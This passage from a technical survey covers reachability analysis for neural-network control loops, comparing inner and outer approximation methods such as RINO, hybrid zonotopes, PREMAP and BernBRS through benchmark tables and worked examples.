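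Curvature makes this worse because a skewed box has straight sides. A strip 0.001 wide that follows a circle of radius 1 cannot contain a straight segment longer than about 0.09, however long the strip is.

Both effects occur in B1, a small benchmark with the equations x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = u·x₂² − x₁. In Goubault and Putot's plots, the skewed boxes are fairly precise in the early time steps and rotate to follow the sampled states. Later the samples lie almost on a curve, which they say makes the inner set "extremely difficult to estimate".

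### What RINO achieved on the benchmarks

The test set covers nine kinds of plant. In Mountain Car, a weak engine has to get a car out of a valley. TORA is a cart on a spring with a rotating weight, and B1 to B5 are artificial systems with two or three variables. The networks are small, with three layers of 20 neurons for TORA and B1 and two layers of 200 for Mountain Car. The following table gives the inner width at the final time as a percentage of the outer width, in the order of the state variables:

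| Benchmark | tanh controller | sigmoid controller |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, discrete time | not tested | 51, 50 |
| Mountain Car, continuous time | not tested | all empty |
| TORA | 49, 70, empty, empty | 25, 66, empty, empty |
| Cruise control | 100, 100, 100, 74, empty, empty | not tested |
| B1 | all empty | 25, empty |
| B2 | not tested | all empty |
| B3 | 31, empty | 30, empty |
| B4 | empty, 58, empty | empty, 55, empty |
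| B5 | all empty | all empty |

The three perfect scores are for the lead car's variables in the cruise control benchmark, which the network does not influence. For variables the network does influence, the inner interval is at most three quarters as wide as the outer one.

The inner interval can be empty even when the outer interval is comparatively narrow. For the position in Mountain Car, the outer interval is 0.135 wide in continuous time and 0.188 wide in discrete time, yet only the discrete version has an inner interval. Goubault and Putot's slides list this loss of accuracy as "to be investigated".

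Shorter time steps do not reliably help. In 2019, Goubault and Putot had suggested that a program could watch the distance between the inner and outer sets and, when it grows too large, switch to shorter steps or a higher Taylor order. For B1 with the sigmoid controller, shorter steps had the opposite effect:

| Time step | Outer interval for x₁ | Inner interval for x₁ | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
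| 0.05 | [0.102, 0.153] | [0.121, 0.134] | 0.6 s |
| 0.01 | [0.080, 0.175] | empty | 3.1 s |

The outer width grew from 0.052 to 0.094. A shorter step makes the Taylor remainder smaller, but RINO then simplifies its sets 700 times instead of 140 over the seven seconds, and each simplification loses some precision. Goubault and Putot describe the precision as relatively stable across time steps, which is true of most of the benchmarks but clearly not of B1. Precision on B3 even improved, with the inner share for x₁ rising from 31 to 37 percent under the tanh controller.

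### Proving a violation in B1

B1 with the sigmoid controller is also the paper's example of a refuted safety property. The system starts with x₁ between 0.8 and 0.9 and x₂ between 0.5 and 0.6, and x₁ must never exceed 1. Since x₁′ = x₂ is positive at the start, x₁ initially rises and could exceed 1 early in the run.

The outer interval for x₁ crosses the limit, which by itself shows only that a violation is possible. The inner interval also crosses it, which proves the violation. The collapse of the joint set does not affect this conclusion, because the requirement limits only x₁.

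Goubault and Putot also plotted states from sampled runs and found their range almost indistinguishable from the outer interval. Some of those runs therefore very probably exceed 1, and a rigorous enclosure of one such run would also have proved the violation. At the final time, the inner interval for x₁ covers only a quarter of the outer one, even though the samples suggest that the outer one is tight. The gap between the two intervals can thus come mostly from the inner one, which matters when diagnosing a failed verification.

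### Speed and precision in 2022

Goubault and Putot compared RINO with Verisig 2.0 and ReachNN\*, two tools that compute only outer approximations. All three ran on the same laptop. RINO used a fixed time step of 0.05, and the other two used the settings from Verisig 2.0's published test package. With the same fixed step as RINO, Verisig 2.0 became too imprecise to finish any benchmark tried except TORA.

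In the paper's table of results, RINO is 39 to 501 times faster than Verisig 2.0 and 9 to 215 times faster than ReachNN\*. RINO's times include computing the inner approximations. The text gives a different range of speedups, 13 to 638.5. The abstract claims a speedup of at least one order of magnitude, but the speedup over ReachNN\* on B5 is slightly smaller than that. ReachNN\* ran out of memory on TORA and out of time on cruise control.

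RINO and Verisig 2.0 were similarly precise overall. ReachNN\*'s intervals ranged from about as wide as RINO's to 14 times as wide. The paper singles out B1 and B2 as cases where RINO was substantially more precise than Verisig 2.0, but for B1 this depended on the time step. With the sigmoid controller, Verisig 2.0's intervals were 112 and 141 percent as wide as RINO's at a step of 0.05, but only 62 and 58 percent as wide at a step of 0.01.

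The two tools give incompatible results on TORA. For the fourth state variable at the final time, RINO gives [0.307, 0.332] with the tanh controller, and Verisig 2.0 gives [0.492, 0.524]. Two outer approximations of the same reachable set must overlap, so either the tools analysed different systems or times, or at least one result is wrong. The results for the sigmoid controller conflict in the same way. This conflict makes the width comparison for TORA hard to interpret, and Goubault and Putot do not discuss it.

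### More general quantifiers

RINO's robust sets let the initial state depend on the disturbance. A designer may instead want to fix the start and the command in advance and still reach a given state under every disturbance. Reaching it at one exact moment is usually too much to ask, so the requirement allows any moment up to T:

there exist u and x₀ such that for all w there exists s in [0, T] with φ(s; x₀, u, w) = z.

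Goubault and Putot (2023), in *Guaranteed approximations of arbitrarily quantified reachability problems*, handle such requirements with the mean-value bounds for several layers of quantifiers. For the forward position of a Dubbins vehicle within half a second, they obtained the inner interval [−0.095, 0.590] and the outer interval [−0.1, 0.605]. Mathematica's exact quantifier elimination gave [−0.1, 0.595] for a polynomial approximation of the same problem. It took about 25 seconds for this one variable and timed out on position and heading together. The interval method took about 0.3 seconds for the same variable and also found a joint inner box for a slightly relaxed version of the full problem.

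A linear example from the same paper isolates the looseness caused by dividing inputs among outputs. Its derivatives are constant, so they add no looseness, yet the joint inner box is [−1, 5] × [−3, 1] and the outer box is [−3, 7] × [−7, 5], which has five times the area. The number of possible assignments grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so Goubault and Putot recommend the simple rule of giving each input to the output most sensitive to it.

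The method scales well for a single output. A linear problem with 2,000 variables and 1,000 alternations took 28 seconds, and a vehicle example with 50 control steps took 149 seconds. None of the examples contains a neural network.

### Other inner methods for nonlinear plants

Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and Althoff, in *Inner Approximations of Reachable Sets for Nonlinear Systems using the Minkowski Difference*, carry an inner set forward directly. At each step they replace the plant with a linear approximation, which gives a set A of approximate next states and a set B that contains every possible approximation error. Adding every error in B to every point of A gives the outer set. The inner set is the Minkowski difference of A and B, which contains only the points that stay in A no matter which error from B is added. If A = [0, 10] and B = [−1, 1], the outer set is [−1, 11] and the inner set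 is [1, 9].

The proof again uses Brouwer's theorem and requires the error to depend continuously on the initial state. The paper includes a counterexample in which A and B are both [−1, 1] and the error jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. The Minkowski difference contains 0, but the system never reaches it. A controller that picks its action from a list can cause such jumps.

The method starts each step from the previous inner set, so its losses accumulate, but it still did well against RINO and an older scaling method. The scaling method shrinks an outer set until it no longer touches the enclosed image of the starting set's boundary. The percentages below compare the width of the inner set with that of simulated extreme runs, for whichever variable comes out worst:

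| Plant (state variables) | Minkowski difference | RINO | Scaling method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine (2) | 78%, 3.9 s | 0%, 16.4 s | 61%, 40 s |
| Higgins–Selkov (2) | 85%, 2.5 s | 81%, 10 s | 59%, 57 s |
| Rössler (3) | 73%, 1.1 s | 31%, 2.3 s | 71%, 32 s |
| Lotka–Volterra (5) | 77%, 1.0 s | 79%, 7.8 s | 82%, 238 s |
| Biological model (7) | 75%, 0.6 s | 98%, 2.2 s | 88%, 82 s |

RINO's percentages are for separate intervals, which are easier to obtain than the joint sets of the other two methods. On the chaotic Rössler system, all three inner approximations are empty from time 3 on.

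Wetzlinger and colleagues treat only plants without inputs and leave inputs, which a neural controller would supply, to future work. But their argument does not need derivative bounds for the error, so it could be useful for ReLU networks. For the loop x − 0.5·ReLU(x) on [−r, r], the argument gives the inner interval [−0.75r, 0.5r] if ReLU(x) is written as x/2 plus an error between 0 and r/2. The mean-value theorem gives only [−0.5r, 0.5r], and the true range is [−r, 0.5r].

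*Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (2024) also works from the boundary of the starting set. Earlier boundary methods either required the starting set to be a box or covered its boundary with boxes, which made the inner sets too small. The new method instead extracts and refines the boundary of a zonotope. Boundary methods suit ordinary differential equations because different solutions never merge, so interior points stay in the interior.

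A sampled controller can drive different initial states to the same state. With the plant x′ = u and the command u = −x(0) held for one second, every initial state ends at exactly 0. Before applying a boundary method to a sampled loop, one would have to prove that different states stay apart.

*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tries another inner method on loops with networks, working backward from a target. The method first computes an outer box of the starting states that can lead to the target, then looks for the largest part of this box whose outer forward image stays inside the target. Like the inner sets in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, this part contains starting states that are certain to lead to the target, whereas RINO's inner sets contain reachable final states.

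## Exact and adjustable reachable sets for ReLU controllers

All the methods so far leave some slack in the inner bound, the outer bound or both. Neither bound needs any slack if the controller is a ReLU network h and the plant is linear and advances in discrete steps,

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·h(x(t)),

where A and B are fixed matrices. After any fixed number of steps, the reachable set is a finite union of polytopes, and a program can write it down exactly.

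### One linear map for each pattern of active neurons

Suppose we fix which neurons are active. An active ReLU returns its input and an inactive one returns 0, so the network reduces to u = Kx + k, and the next state is (A + BK)x + Bk. This formula holds for states that give every active neuron an input of at least 0 and every inactive neuron an input of at most 0. These conditions are linear inequalities in x, so the states in the starting box that satisfy them form a polytope, which the formula maps to another polytope. The reachable set after one step is the union of these images over all choices of active neurons.

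Take a cart with position p and velocity v. In each step, p increases by v and v increases by the command u. The controller is the two-neuron network from the section on output ranges with its sign reversed,

u = −ReLU(p) + ReLU(p − 0.5),

and the cart starts at rest with p between −1 and 1. After one step its position is unchanged, and its velocity equals the command.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Starting positions | Reachable states (p, v) |
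|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | −1 to 0 | segment from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) |
| active | inactive | 0 to 0.5 | segment from (0, 0) to (0.5, −0.5) |
| active | active | 0.5 to 1 | segment from (0.5, −0.5) to (1, −0.5) |
| inactive | active | none | empty |

The reachable set is a line with two bends. Suppose the cart must never be at a position between 0.5 and 0.6 with a velocity between −0.3 and −0.2. The cart meets this requirement because its velocity at those positions is −0.5. But the straight segment between the reachable points (0, 0) and (1, −0.5) passes through the unsafe point (0.5, −0.25), so every convex outer approximation contains that point. A method that uses convex sets can prove safety here only by splitting the starting positions.

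Earlier exact methods worked with convex pieces. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, represent the union of these pieces as a single hybrid zonotope. They prove that it contains exactly the reachable states, so the inner and outer approximations coincide (I = R = O).

### Encoding a ReLU in a hybrid zonotope

A hybrid zonotope is a zonotope with two additions: variables that can only be −1 or 1, and linear equations that the variables must satisfy. In symbols, it is the set

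{ c + Gξ + Hβ : each ξ_i ∈ [−1, 1], each β_j ∈ {−1, 1}, Cξ + Dβ = d }.

The columns of G are the continuous generators, and the columns of H are the binary generators. Fixing all the binary variables leaves a constrained zonotope, which is a convex polytope. A hybrid zonotope with n binary variables is therefore a union of up to 2^n convex polytopes.

Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, encode a ReLU with input z in [−a, a] and output y by starting from a parallelogram:

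z = (a/2)(ξ₁ + ξ₂), y = (a/2)(ξ₁ + 1).

The graph of the ReLU consists of two edges of this parallelogram. On the edge ξ₁ = −1 the output is 0, and on the edge ξ₂ = 1 it equals the input. Two equations, given here in a slightly simplified form, select one of the edges:

ξ₁ + 1 = ξ₃ + β, ξ₂ − 1 = ξ₄ + β.

If β = −1, the first equation becomes ξ₁ = ξ₃ − 2. Both variables lie between −1 and 1, so ξ₁ must be −1 and the neuron is inactive. The second equation only sets ξ₄ = ξ₂. If β = 1, the second equation becomes ξ₂ = ξ₄ + 2, which forces ξ₂ = 1 and makes the neuron active.

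One ReLU therefore takes four continuous generators, one binary generator and two equations. A third equation relates z to the output of the previous layer. The encoding is exact for any a that covers the neuron's inputs. Two more ReLUs per command can clip it to an interval, so command limits can also be encoded exactly. *zonoLAB* (2023), a MATLAB toolbox, automatically builds the hybrid zonotope of a given ReLU network.

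### Following the cart through the loop

For the cart, the program writes the starting position as p = ξ₀. It adds one copy of the ReLU encoding for each neuron, with inputs ξ₀ and ξ₀ − 0.5 and outputs y₁ and y₂. The next state is (ξ₀, −y₁ + y₂). By Ortiz and colleagues' theorem, this set has 1 + 4·2 = 9 continuous generators, 2 binaries and 3·2 + 2 = 8 equations, the last two of which match the network's input to the two state variables.

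The position and the command both depend on ξ₀, so they do not vary independently. Zhang and Xu point out that computing the sets A·x and B·h(x) separately and adding them would give only an outer approximation. For the cart, that approximation would be the rectangle [−1, 1] × [−0.5, 0], which has an area of 1, while the true set is a line with no area.

A second step needs another copy of both neurons, for a total of four binaries. The cart's position has not yet changed when the controller reads it again, so the controller repeats its first command. The reachable set is still three segments, from (−1, 0) to (0, 0), then to (0, −1), then to (0.5, −1). Only three of the 16 combinations of binary values give more than a single point.

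N neurons over k steps need up to kN binary variables. Zhang and Xu's first encoding needed up to about 2^N for a single pass through the network, because each neuron could double the size of the description. Trained networks use far fewer activation patterns than the binary variables allow. Ortiz and colleagues tested a controller with 12 neurons over five steps, starting from a small box. The set had 60 binary variables, but only eight combinations of their values satisfied the equations. These eight combinations divide the starting box into regions, each with its own sequence of linear control laws. For a network with 40 neurons that approximates a function of two variables, 829 of about a trillion combinations were feasible.

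### Deciding whether the set is unsafe

The hybrid zonotope describes the reachable set without listing its pieces. To check whether it intersects an unsafe set L, one solves a mixed-integer linear program for values of ξ and β that satisfy all the constraints, including equations that require a point of one set to equal a point of the other. The program is like the one for the network alone, but it spans all the steps up to time t. Zhang and Xu minimise the largest absolute value among the continuous variables. The two sets are disjoint if the minimum exceeds 1 or no solution exists, and they intersect otherwise.

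The test is both necessary and sufficient, so a solver that finishes either proves safety or refutes it. If it refutes safety, the solution includes the value of ξ₀, which gives a starting state for a violating run. The result can be "unknown" only if the solver runs out of time or if the sets come so close to just touching that floating-point errors matter.

The solver takes most of the computing time. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, worked backward from an unsafe set for a plant with two state variables and a controller with 15 neurons plus clipping. Their encoding joins the two line segments of each ReLU's graph directly. It uses six continuous generators and five equations per neuron, but still only one binary generator. Describing the sets for five steps took 0.007 seconds, and solving the programs took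 0.560 seconds. The computation proved the system safe, whereas two methods based on linear relaxation had raised a false alarm.

These guarantees cover only the discrete steps. If the plant follows a linear differential equation, the cart might pass through an unsafe region between two control times, and ruling this out requires a separate bound.

### Relaxing some of the neurons

Each binary variable can be made continuous, which gives a looser set. If β may take any value between −1 and 1, the two equations for a ReLU only require ξ₁ ≤ β ≤ ξ₂. The point (z, y) can then lie anywhere in the triangle with corners (−a, 0), (0, 0) and (a, a), which is the triangle relaxation from the section on output ranges. The choice of a now matters, because an input interval that is wider than necessary makes the triangle larger than necessary.

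For the cart, the inputs of the two neurons range over [−1, 1] and [−1.5, 0.5]. With triangles fitted to these intervals, the set after one step grows as follows:

| Neurons relaxed | Binaries | Range of velocity | Area of the joint set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | [−0.5, 0] | 0 |
| Second | 1 | [−0.5, 0.25] | 0.375 |
| First | 1 | [−0.75, 0] | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 | [−0.75, 0.25] | 0.875 |

Each relaxed neuron adds the area of its own triangle. If only one binary variable is available, keeping the first neuron exact is better, although relaxing either neuron widens the velocity range by the same amount.

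Relaxing every binary does not generally give the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the reachable set. For the cart, the hull contains only velocities between −0.5 and 0. Zhang and Xu state a theorem that relaxing their first, larger encoding always produces the hull. This is true for a single union of two polytopes, but their algorithm also cuts the set in two at each neuron's threshold, and a relaxed set, once cut, can include points outside the hull of the exact set cut the same way. The two-neuron network is a counterexample to the theorem, because relaxing all its binaries in that encoding admits an output of 0.75, although the true outputs lie between 0 and 0.5.

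*Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) studies representations whose relaxation is exactly the hull. These can be much larger than ordinary encodings. In an example with 20 neurons and two inputs, the hull of a region where the network's output exceeds a threshold has 2,047 generators and 1,792 equations, while the ordinary encoding of such a network has about 100 generators and 60 equations.

### An adjustable method and its measured cost

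Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems With Tunable Accuracy and Efficiency*, control the slack with two parameters, both of which simplify the network. The plant remains linear.

The relaxation parameter γ lies between 0 and 1. For a neuron whose input ranges from α < 0 to β > 0, the method divides the smaller of |α| and β by the larger. If the ratio is at most γ, the method replaces the exact graph with a triangle. The ratios for the cart's neurons are 1 and 1/3, so γ = 0.4 relaxes only the second neuron. Neurons whose inputs never change sign need no binary variable, whatever the value of γ.

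The merging tolerance δ̄ determines which neurons the method deletes. Within each layer, the method looks for groups of neurons whose output ranges all fit into an interval of radius at most δ̄. It deletes these neurons and passes their ranges on to the next layer as an independent error. Like interval arithmetic, this discards the dependence of their outputs on the state.

With both parameters at zero, the computed set is exact. The paper says that larger values generally reduce computing time at the price of larger sets, but its forward experiment does not bear this out. The plant was a linearised ground robot with four state variables, and the controller had 100 neurons. Zhang and colleagues set γ = 0 and computed five steps for three tolerances, expressed as a share of the largest neuron range in each layer:

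| Merging tolerance | Neurons left in steps 1 to 5 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact) | not reported | 47.36 s |
| 4% | 4, 3, 7, 13, 9 | 62.78 s |
| 6% | 1, 5, 5, 10, 11 | 70.15 s |

The sets grew with the tolerance, as expected, but so did the computation time. The exact computation was both the tightest and the fastest. Zhang and colleagues do not comment on this. One possible reason is that the simplification requires solving mixed-integer programs to bound every neuron and choose the groups, which may take longer than the time the smaller networks save. The paper shows the error only in plots, so it gives no numbers for the precision lost at each tolerance. Since γ stayed at zero, the experiment also did not test the effect of relaxing neurons.

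The plots show that the adjustable sets stay fairly tight over the five steps, while the sets from two other tools, NNV and ReachLP, become looser.

### A fixed budget of binaries

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, set the number of remaining binaries directly, whereas an engineer who chooses a threshold like γ does not know how many will remain. Their system has two recurrent networks, which keep an internal memory from one step to the next. One is the controller and the other imitates the plant.

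The method first bounds the input of every neuron at every time step. If the input ranges over [α, β] and can change sign, the neuron is unstable and gets the score |α|·β/2, the area of its triangle relaxation. Across all layers and time steps, the method keeps the N_b unstable neurons with the highest scores exact and relaxes the rest. For the cart, the scores are 0.5 and 0.375, so with a budget of one binary the method keeps the first neuron exact, which is the better choice according to the table above.

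Zhang and Xu prove that the computed set never grows when N_b increases. This is because a larger budget keeps every exact neuron exact and adds more, and replacing a triangle with the exact graph can only remove points. Once N_b reaches the number of unstable neurons, the set is exact. In the cart example, the area falls from 0.875 to 0.375 and then to 0 as the budget rises from zero to two.

The main example is a system of two carts connected by springs and dampers, with a plant network of 4 units and a controller of 8. The numbers of unstable neurons at steps 2 to 5 were 3, 5, 6 and 9, so nine binary variables were enough for exact sets throughout. A budget of two binary variables gave visibly larger sets. The paper reports no running times, so how much time a smaller budget saves is unknown.

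CROWN, a fast back-substitution method, can compute the bounds on the neurons' inputs in place of two mixed-integer programs per neuron. Looser bounds leave the exact set unchanged but may classify more neurons as unstable, which adds binary variables. The set is exact only for the network that imitates the plant, so a proof about that network does not cover the difference between its predictions and the behaviour of the physical carts.

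### Nonlinear plants

Hybrid zonotopes have flat faces, so they cannot represent the curved sets that nonlinear plants produce. *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) keeps the ReLU network exact and encloses only the plant. It breaks the plant's equations into functions of one variable, such as a sine or a square, and encloses the graph of each in a chain of small polytopes. The state, command and next state must satisfy both the exact network and the enclosure of the plant.

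Propagating a set through a ReLU controller adds no error, so all the looseness in the computed reachable set comes from the plant enclosure. An engineer can tighten the result by refining that enclosure alone, and the result approaches the exact set as the enclosure error goes to zero. With a tanh or sigmoid controller, the network needs an enclosure too, which also adds error.

For each one-variable function, an enclosure with N breakpoints has N − 1 pieces and needs one binary variable per piece. If the function's second derivative is at most M, a straight line across a piece of width w is off by at most Mw²/8. Doubling the number of pieces cuts this error bound to a quarter but doubles the number of binary variables. For x² on [0, 1], the error is at most 1/64 with four pieces and at most 1/256 with eight.

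Some plants need little refinement. In the cruise control benchmark, the only nonlinear term is the air drag, 0.0001v², which a single straight line matches to within 0.0025 for speeds between 20 and 30. But the benchmark uses continuous time, so an enclosure would also have to cover the error from discretizing the differential equation.

The computed set is now only an outer approximation, so an intersection with the unsafe set no longer proves a violation. The solver still returns a starting state, and a validated simulation from that state can confirm a violation. If the simulated run is safe, the solver's solution relied on slack in the plant enclosure. Another starting state may still be unsafe.

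### How far exact sets scale

With 100 neurons and 50 control steps, the cruise control benchmark needs up to 5,000 binary variables, plus any for the drag. Neurons that stay active or stay inactive need none, but larger starting sets and longer horizons make more neurons unstable. Lemesle and colleagues write that hybrid zonotopes currently work only for small networks because the mixed-integer programs are so hard to solve.

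Relaxation reduces the number of binaries but does not otherwise shrink the description. In the method for recurrent networks, each unstable neuron still adds three equations and a total of five continuous and binary generators. Even with no binaries left, the linear program for the final step encodes every unstable neuron from all earlier steps.

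## Bounding the set of starting states from both sides

A forward analysis fixes the starting box X₀ and computes where its runs can end. A backward analysis fixes the unsafe set or the goal and computes which starting states lead there. The result shows which part of X₀ causes a problem, and engineers can reuse it for other starting boxes. A backward analysis can also succeed where a forward one fails. If some runs pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a single convex set around all their later positions covers the obstacle, so the forward analysis raises a false alarm. A backward analysis from the obstacle avoids this because it looks only for states that lead to a collision. Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, certified collision avoidance for a linearised ground robot in a scenario where forward reachability failed.

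For a linear plant and a small ReLU network, the hybrid zonotopes from the previous section can give the set of starting states exactly. Larger networks and nonlinear plants usually require bounds.

### May and must sets

Without a disturbance, each start leads to one final state, which is either in the target or not. With a disturbance, one start can lead to many final states. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* therefore defines two sets for a target T and a number of steps t:

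- The must set contains the starts from which every allowed disturbance leads into T after t steps.
- The may set contains the starts from which at least one allowed disturbance does.

A starting state in the must set has to work for every disturbance that follows, whereas the robust reachability described in the first section allowed the starting state to depend on the disturbance.

Suppose a closed loop has next state x/2 + w, where the disturbance w is between −0.25 and 0.25, and the target is [0, 1]. A starting state x is in the must set for one step if both x/2 − 0.25 and x/2 + 0.25 are in the target, so the must set is [0.5, 1.5]. It is in the may set if the interval between these two values intersects the target, so the may set is [−0.5, 2.5].

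| Steps | Must set | Starts that reach the target if w = 0 | May set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.5, 1.5] | [0, 2] | [−0.5, 2.5] |
| 2 | [1.5, 2.5] | [0, 4] | [−1.5, 5.5] |
| 3 | [3.5, 4.5] | [0, 8] | [−3.5, 11.5] |

All these sets are exact, yet after three steps the must and may sets differ by 7 at each end. A program that computes an inner approximation of the must set and an outer approximation of the may set cannot close this gap by refining them. A stronger disturbance can empty the must set. With w between −0.3 and 0.3, for example, no starting state is certain to be in [0, 1] after three steps. Measuring only the slack in the approximations requires an inner and an outer approximation of the same set.

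Each combination of bound and set proves something different about the states at step t:

| Bound | Target | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Outer, may set | unsafe set | every start outside the bound avoids the unsafe set |
| Inner, must set | goal | every start inside the bound reaches the goal |
| Inner, may set | unsafe set | every start inside the bound can end in the unsafe set |
| Outer, must set | goal | every start outside the bound can miss the goal |

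FaBRIC computes the bounds in the first two rows, which are enough to prove that a system is safe and reaches its goal. Its backward test for the goal is stricter than its forward test because it requires the whole starting box to be in the goal at the same step, while the forward test allows different starting states to reach it at different times.

### Cutting the input box with linear bounds

The simplest backward problem involves only the network and is to find the preimage of a target, which is the set of inputs in the box X whose outputs lie in the target. There is no disturbance, so the may and must sets are the same.

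A program cannot simply run the network in reverse, because many inputs can have the same output. For the earlier example y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), whose output peaks at x = 0.5, the preimage of the outputs up to 0.1 is two separate intervals, [−1, 0.1] and [0.9, 1].

Linear bounds on the output avoid the need for an inverse. Suppose the target is y ≥ 0.25 and back-substitution has produced linear functions L and U with L(x) ≤ y(x) ≤ U(x) on the whole box. Every input with L(x) ≥ 0.25 is in the preimage, so these inputs form an inner approximation. No input with U(x) < 0.25 is in the preimage, so the remaining inputs, those with U(x) ≥ 0.25, form an outer approximation.

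For the simpler two-neuron network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), the true preimage of y ≥ 0.25 is [0.25, 1]. The linear bounds have the form

αx − (x + 1)/4 ≤ y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − β(x − 0.5),

where α and β are slopes between 0 and 1. With α = 1, the lower bound reaches 0.25 at x = 2/3, so the inner approximation is [0.667, 1]. With β = 0, the outer approximation is [−0.5, 1].

The best bounds on the output range came from different slopes. They required α = 0.25, which makes the lower bound a constant −0.25 and leaves the inner approximation empty. Likewise, β = 0.5 makes the upper bound a constant 0.75, so the outer approximation is the whole box. A program that approximates a preimage therefore has to choose its slopes by the size of the resulting sets.

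Splitting the box tightens both approximations:

| Splits | Inner | Outer |
|---|---|---|
| None | [0.667, 1] | [−0.5, 1] |
| At 0 | [0.5, 1] | [0.25, 1] |
| At 0 and 0.5 | [0.25, 1] | [0.25, 1] |

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to targets with several linear conditions. In one example, a network assigns each point of a 2 × 2 square to one of four parking lots. The target "lot 1" requires the first score to be at least as high as each of the other three. The program bounds each of the three score differences from below and above. Requiring the three lower bounds to be nonnegative defines an inner polytope within the square, and requiring the same of the upper bounds defines an outer one. For the difference between the first two scores, the lower bound is 2.98 − 4.12x₁ + x₂ and the upper bound is 15.18 − 12.23x₁ − x₂. At the point (0.9, 0.2), the lower bound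 is negative and the upper bound is positive, so this point remains undecided until the program splits the square.

### How PREMAP refines its polytopes

Each run of PREMAP computes either an inner or an outer approximation. PREMAP keeps a list of pieces and repeatedly splits the one whose polytope differs most in volume from the true preimage. It estimates this difference from random samples. Sampling errors can lead to a poor choice of piece, but they cannot make a polytope invalid, because it depends only on the linear bounds.

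The user chooses between splitting inputs and splitting neurons. For input splits, PREMAP tries every input variable and picks the one that most improves the estimated volume. This fails while the inner approximation is empty, because no single split changes the volume. PREMAP therefore uses a smoothed volume that also measures how close the samples come to satisfying the conditions. For three controllers, smoothing reduced the number of inner polytopes by 44 percent on average and halved the running time.

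To split on a neuron, PREMAP picks the ReLU whose threshold divides the samples most evenly. It then adds the condition that this ReLU is active or inactive to the bounds of the rest of the network, using a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that it optimises together with the slopes. On a handwritten-digit classifier with 784 inputs, this raised the inner coverage from 16.5 to 75.1 percent for the largest perturbation tested. For outer approximations, the multipliers stayed close to zero and had almost no effect.

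Zhang and colleagues compared PREMAP with an exact method on the parking network and on nine small networks for the collision avoidance system VerticalCAS (VCAS). The percentages give the volume of the approximation relative to the exact preimage, averaged over the targets or networks:

| Task | Exact method | PREMAP, inner | PREMAP, outer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 13 polytopes, 3,175 s | 4 polytopes, 1.1 s, 95% | 4 polytopes, 1.1 s, 108% |
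| VCAS | 131 polytopes, 6,363 s | 15 polytopes, 10.8 s, 91% | 1 polytope, 1.0 s, 104% |

The last ten percent of precision therefore takes a great deal of computation. The exact method could not handle larger controllers. For these, the targets for PREMAP were an inner approximation with at least 75 percent of the true volume and an outer one with at most 125 percent, and it met both in every configuration. Inner approximations took longer. For the largest controller, with two layers of 256 neurons, and the widest input box, the inner approximation took 677 polytopes and 590 seconds, while the outer one took 43 polytopes and 42 seconds. Zhang and colleagues explain that the boundaries of each small piece already cut down the outer polytope, while the inner polytope has to satisfy stricter conditions within the same boundaries.

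Invprop, an earlier method for preimages, uses the target to tighten the bounds on the hidden neurons. For the parking network, it computed outer approximations faster than PREMAP, and they were slightly tighter. But on the largest controller, its inner approximation covered 44 percent after 361 seconds, while PREMAP's covered 77 percent in 13 seconds.

A preimage can also provide information that an ordinary verifier does not. For one image and a perturbation of up to 0.04 per pixel, α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds. In three seconds, PREMAP found two polytopes of correctly classified inputs that together covered the entire input box, up to sampling error. For a cart-pole controller, α,β-CROWN correctly reported that the controller does not always choose the required action. PREMAP found a region where the controller always does, covering 95 percent of the true preimage.

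### Both bounds from one run

*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) computes an inner and an outer approximation together. It applies to Bernstein networks, whose activations are polynomials with learned coefficients. On an interval, a polynomial in Bernstein form stays between its smallest and largest coefficients. For x² − x on [2, 3], the coefficients are 2, 3.5 and 6, which gives the exact range [2, 6]. For x² on [−1, 1], they are 1, −1 and 1, so the bound is [−1, 1], although the true range is [0, 1]. Splitting the interval at 0 makes the bound exact.

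BernBRS works on patterns. A pattern consists of a box of inputs and, for every neuron, an interval to which its input is restricted. The program processes each pattern in three stages:

1. **Bound.** It encloses every activation between two parallel lines and uses back-substitution to get linear bounds L(x) and U(x) for every condition of the target. Because the lines are parallel, the distance between L and U is the same for all inputs in the pattern.
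2. **Contract.** It works back from the target to discard inputs that cannot reach it. For example, if the target requires a + b ≤ 0.5 and the neuron outputs a and b lie between 0 and 1, neither can exceed 0.5. If an activation is monotonic, the program inverts it by bisection and narrows the interval for the neuron's input, and eventually the input box itself. It can then repeat the first stage with the narrower intervals.
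3. **Split.** If the bounds still leave the pattern undecided, it divides the pattern and returns the parts to the queue.

The program adds a pattern to both approximations if U satisfies every condition in it, and to neither if L violates some condition everywhere in it. When the budget runs out, the program cuts each undecided pattern with the linear bounds, as in the parking example, and adds the resulting pieces to the inner and outer approximations. The result is therefore valid whenever the program stops.

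BernBRS splits whichever input variable or neurons should most reduce the distance between L and U. It can divide this distance exactly among the neurons. With many input variables, halving a neuron's interval is inefficient because the interval allows for all the variables taking their worst values at once, while the neuron stays close to its average for almost all input points. BernBRS therefore restricts several neurons at once to within four standard deviations of their averages and puts the rare exceptions in separate patterns. For p neurons, this creates at most 2p + 1 patterns, compared with 3^p if each neuron's interval were divided into three independently.

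### How BernBRS performs on wide networks

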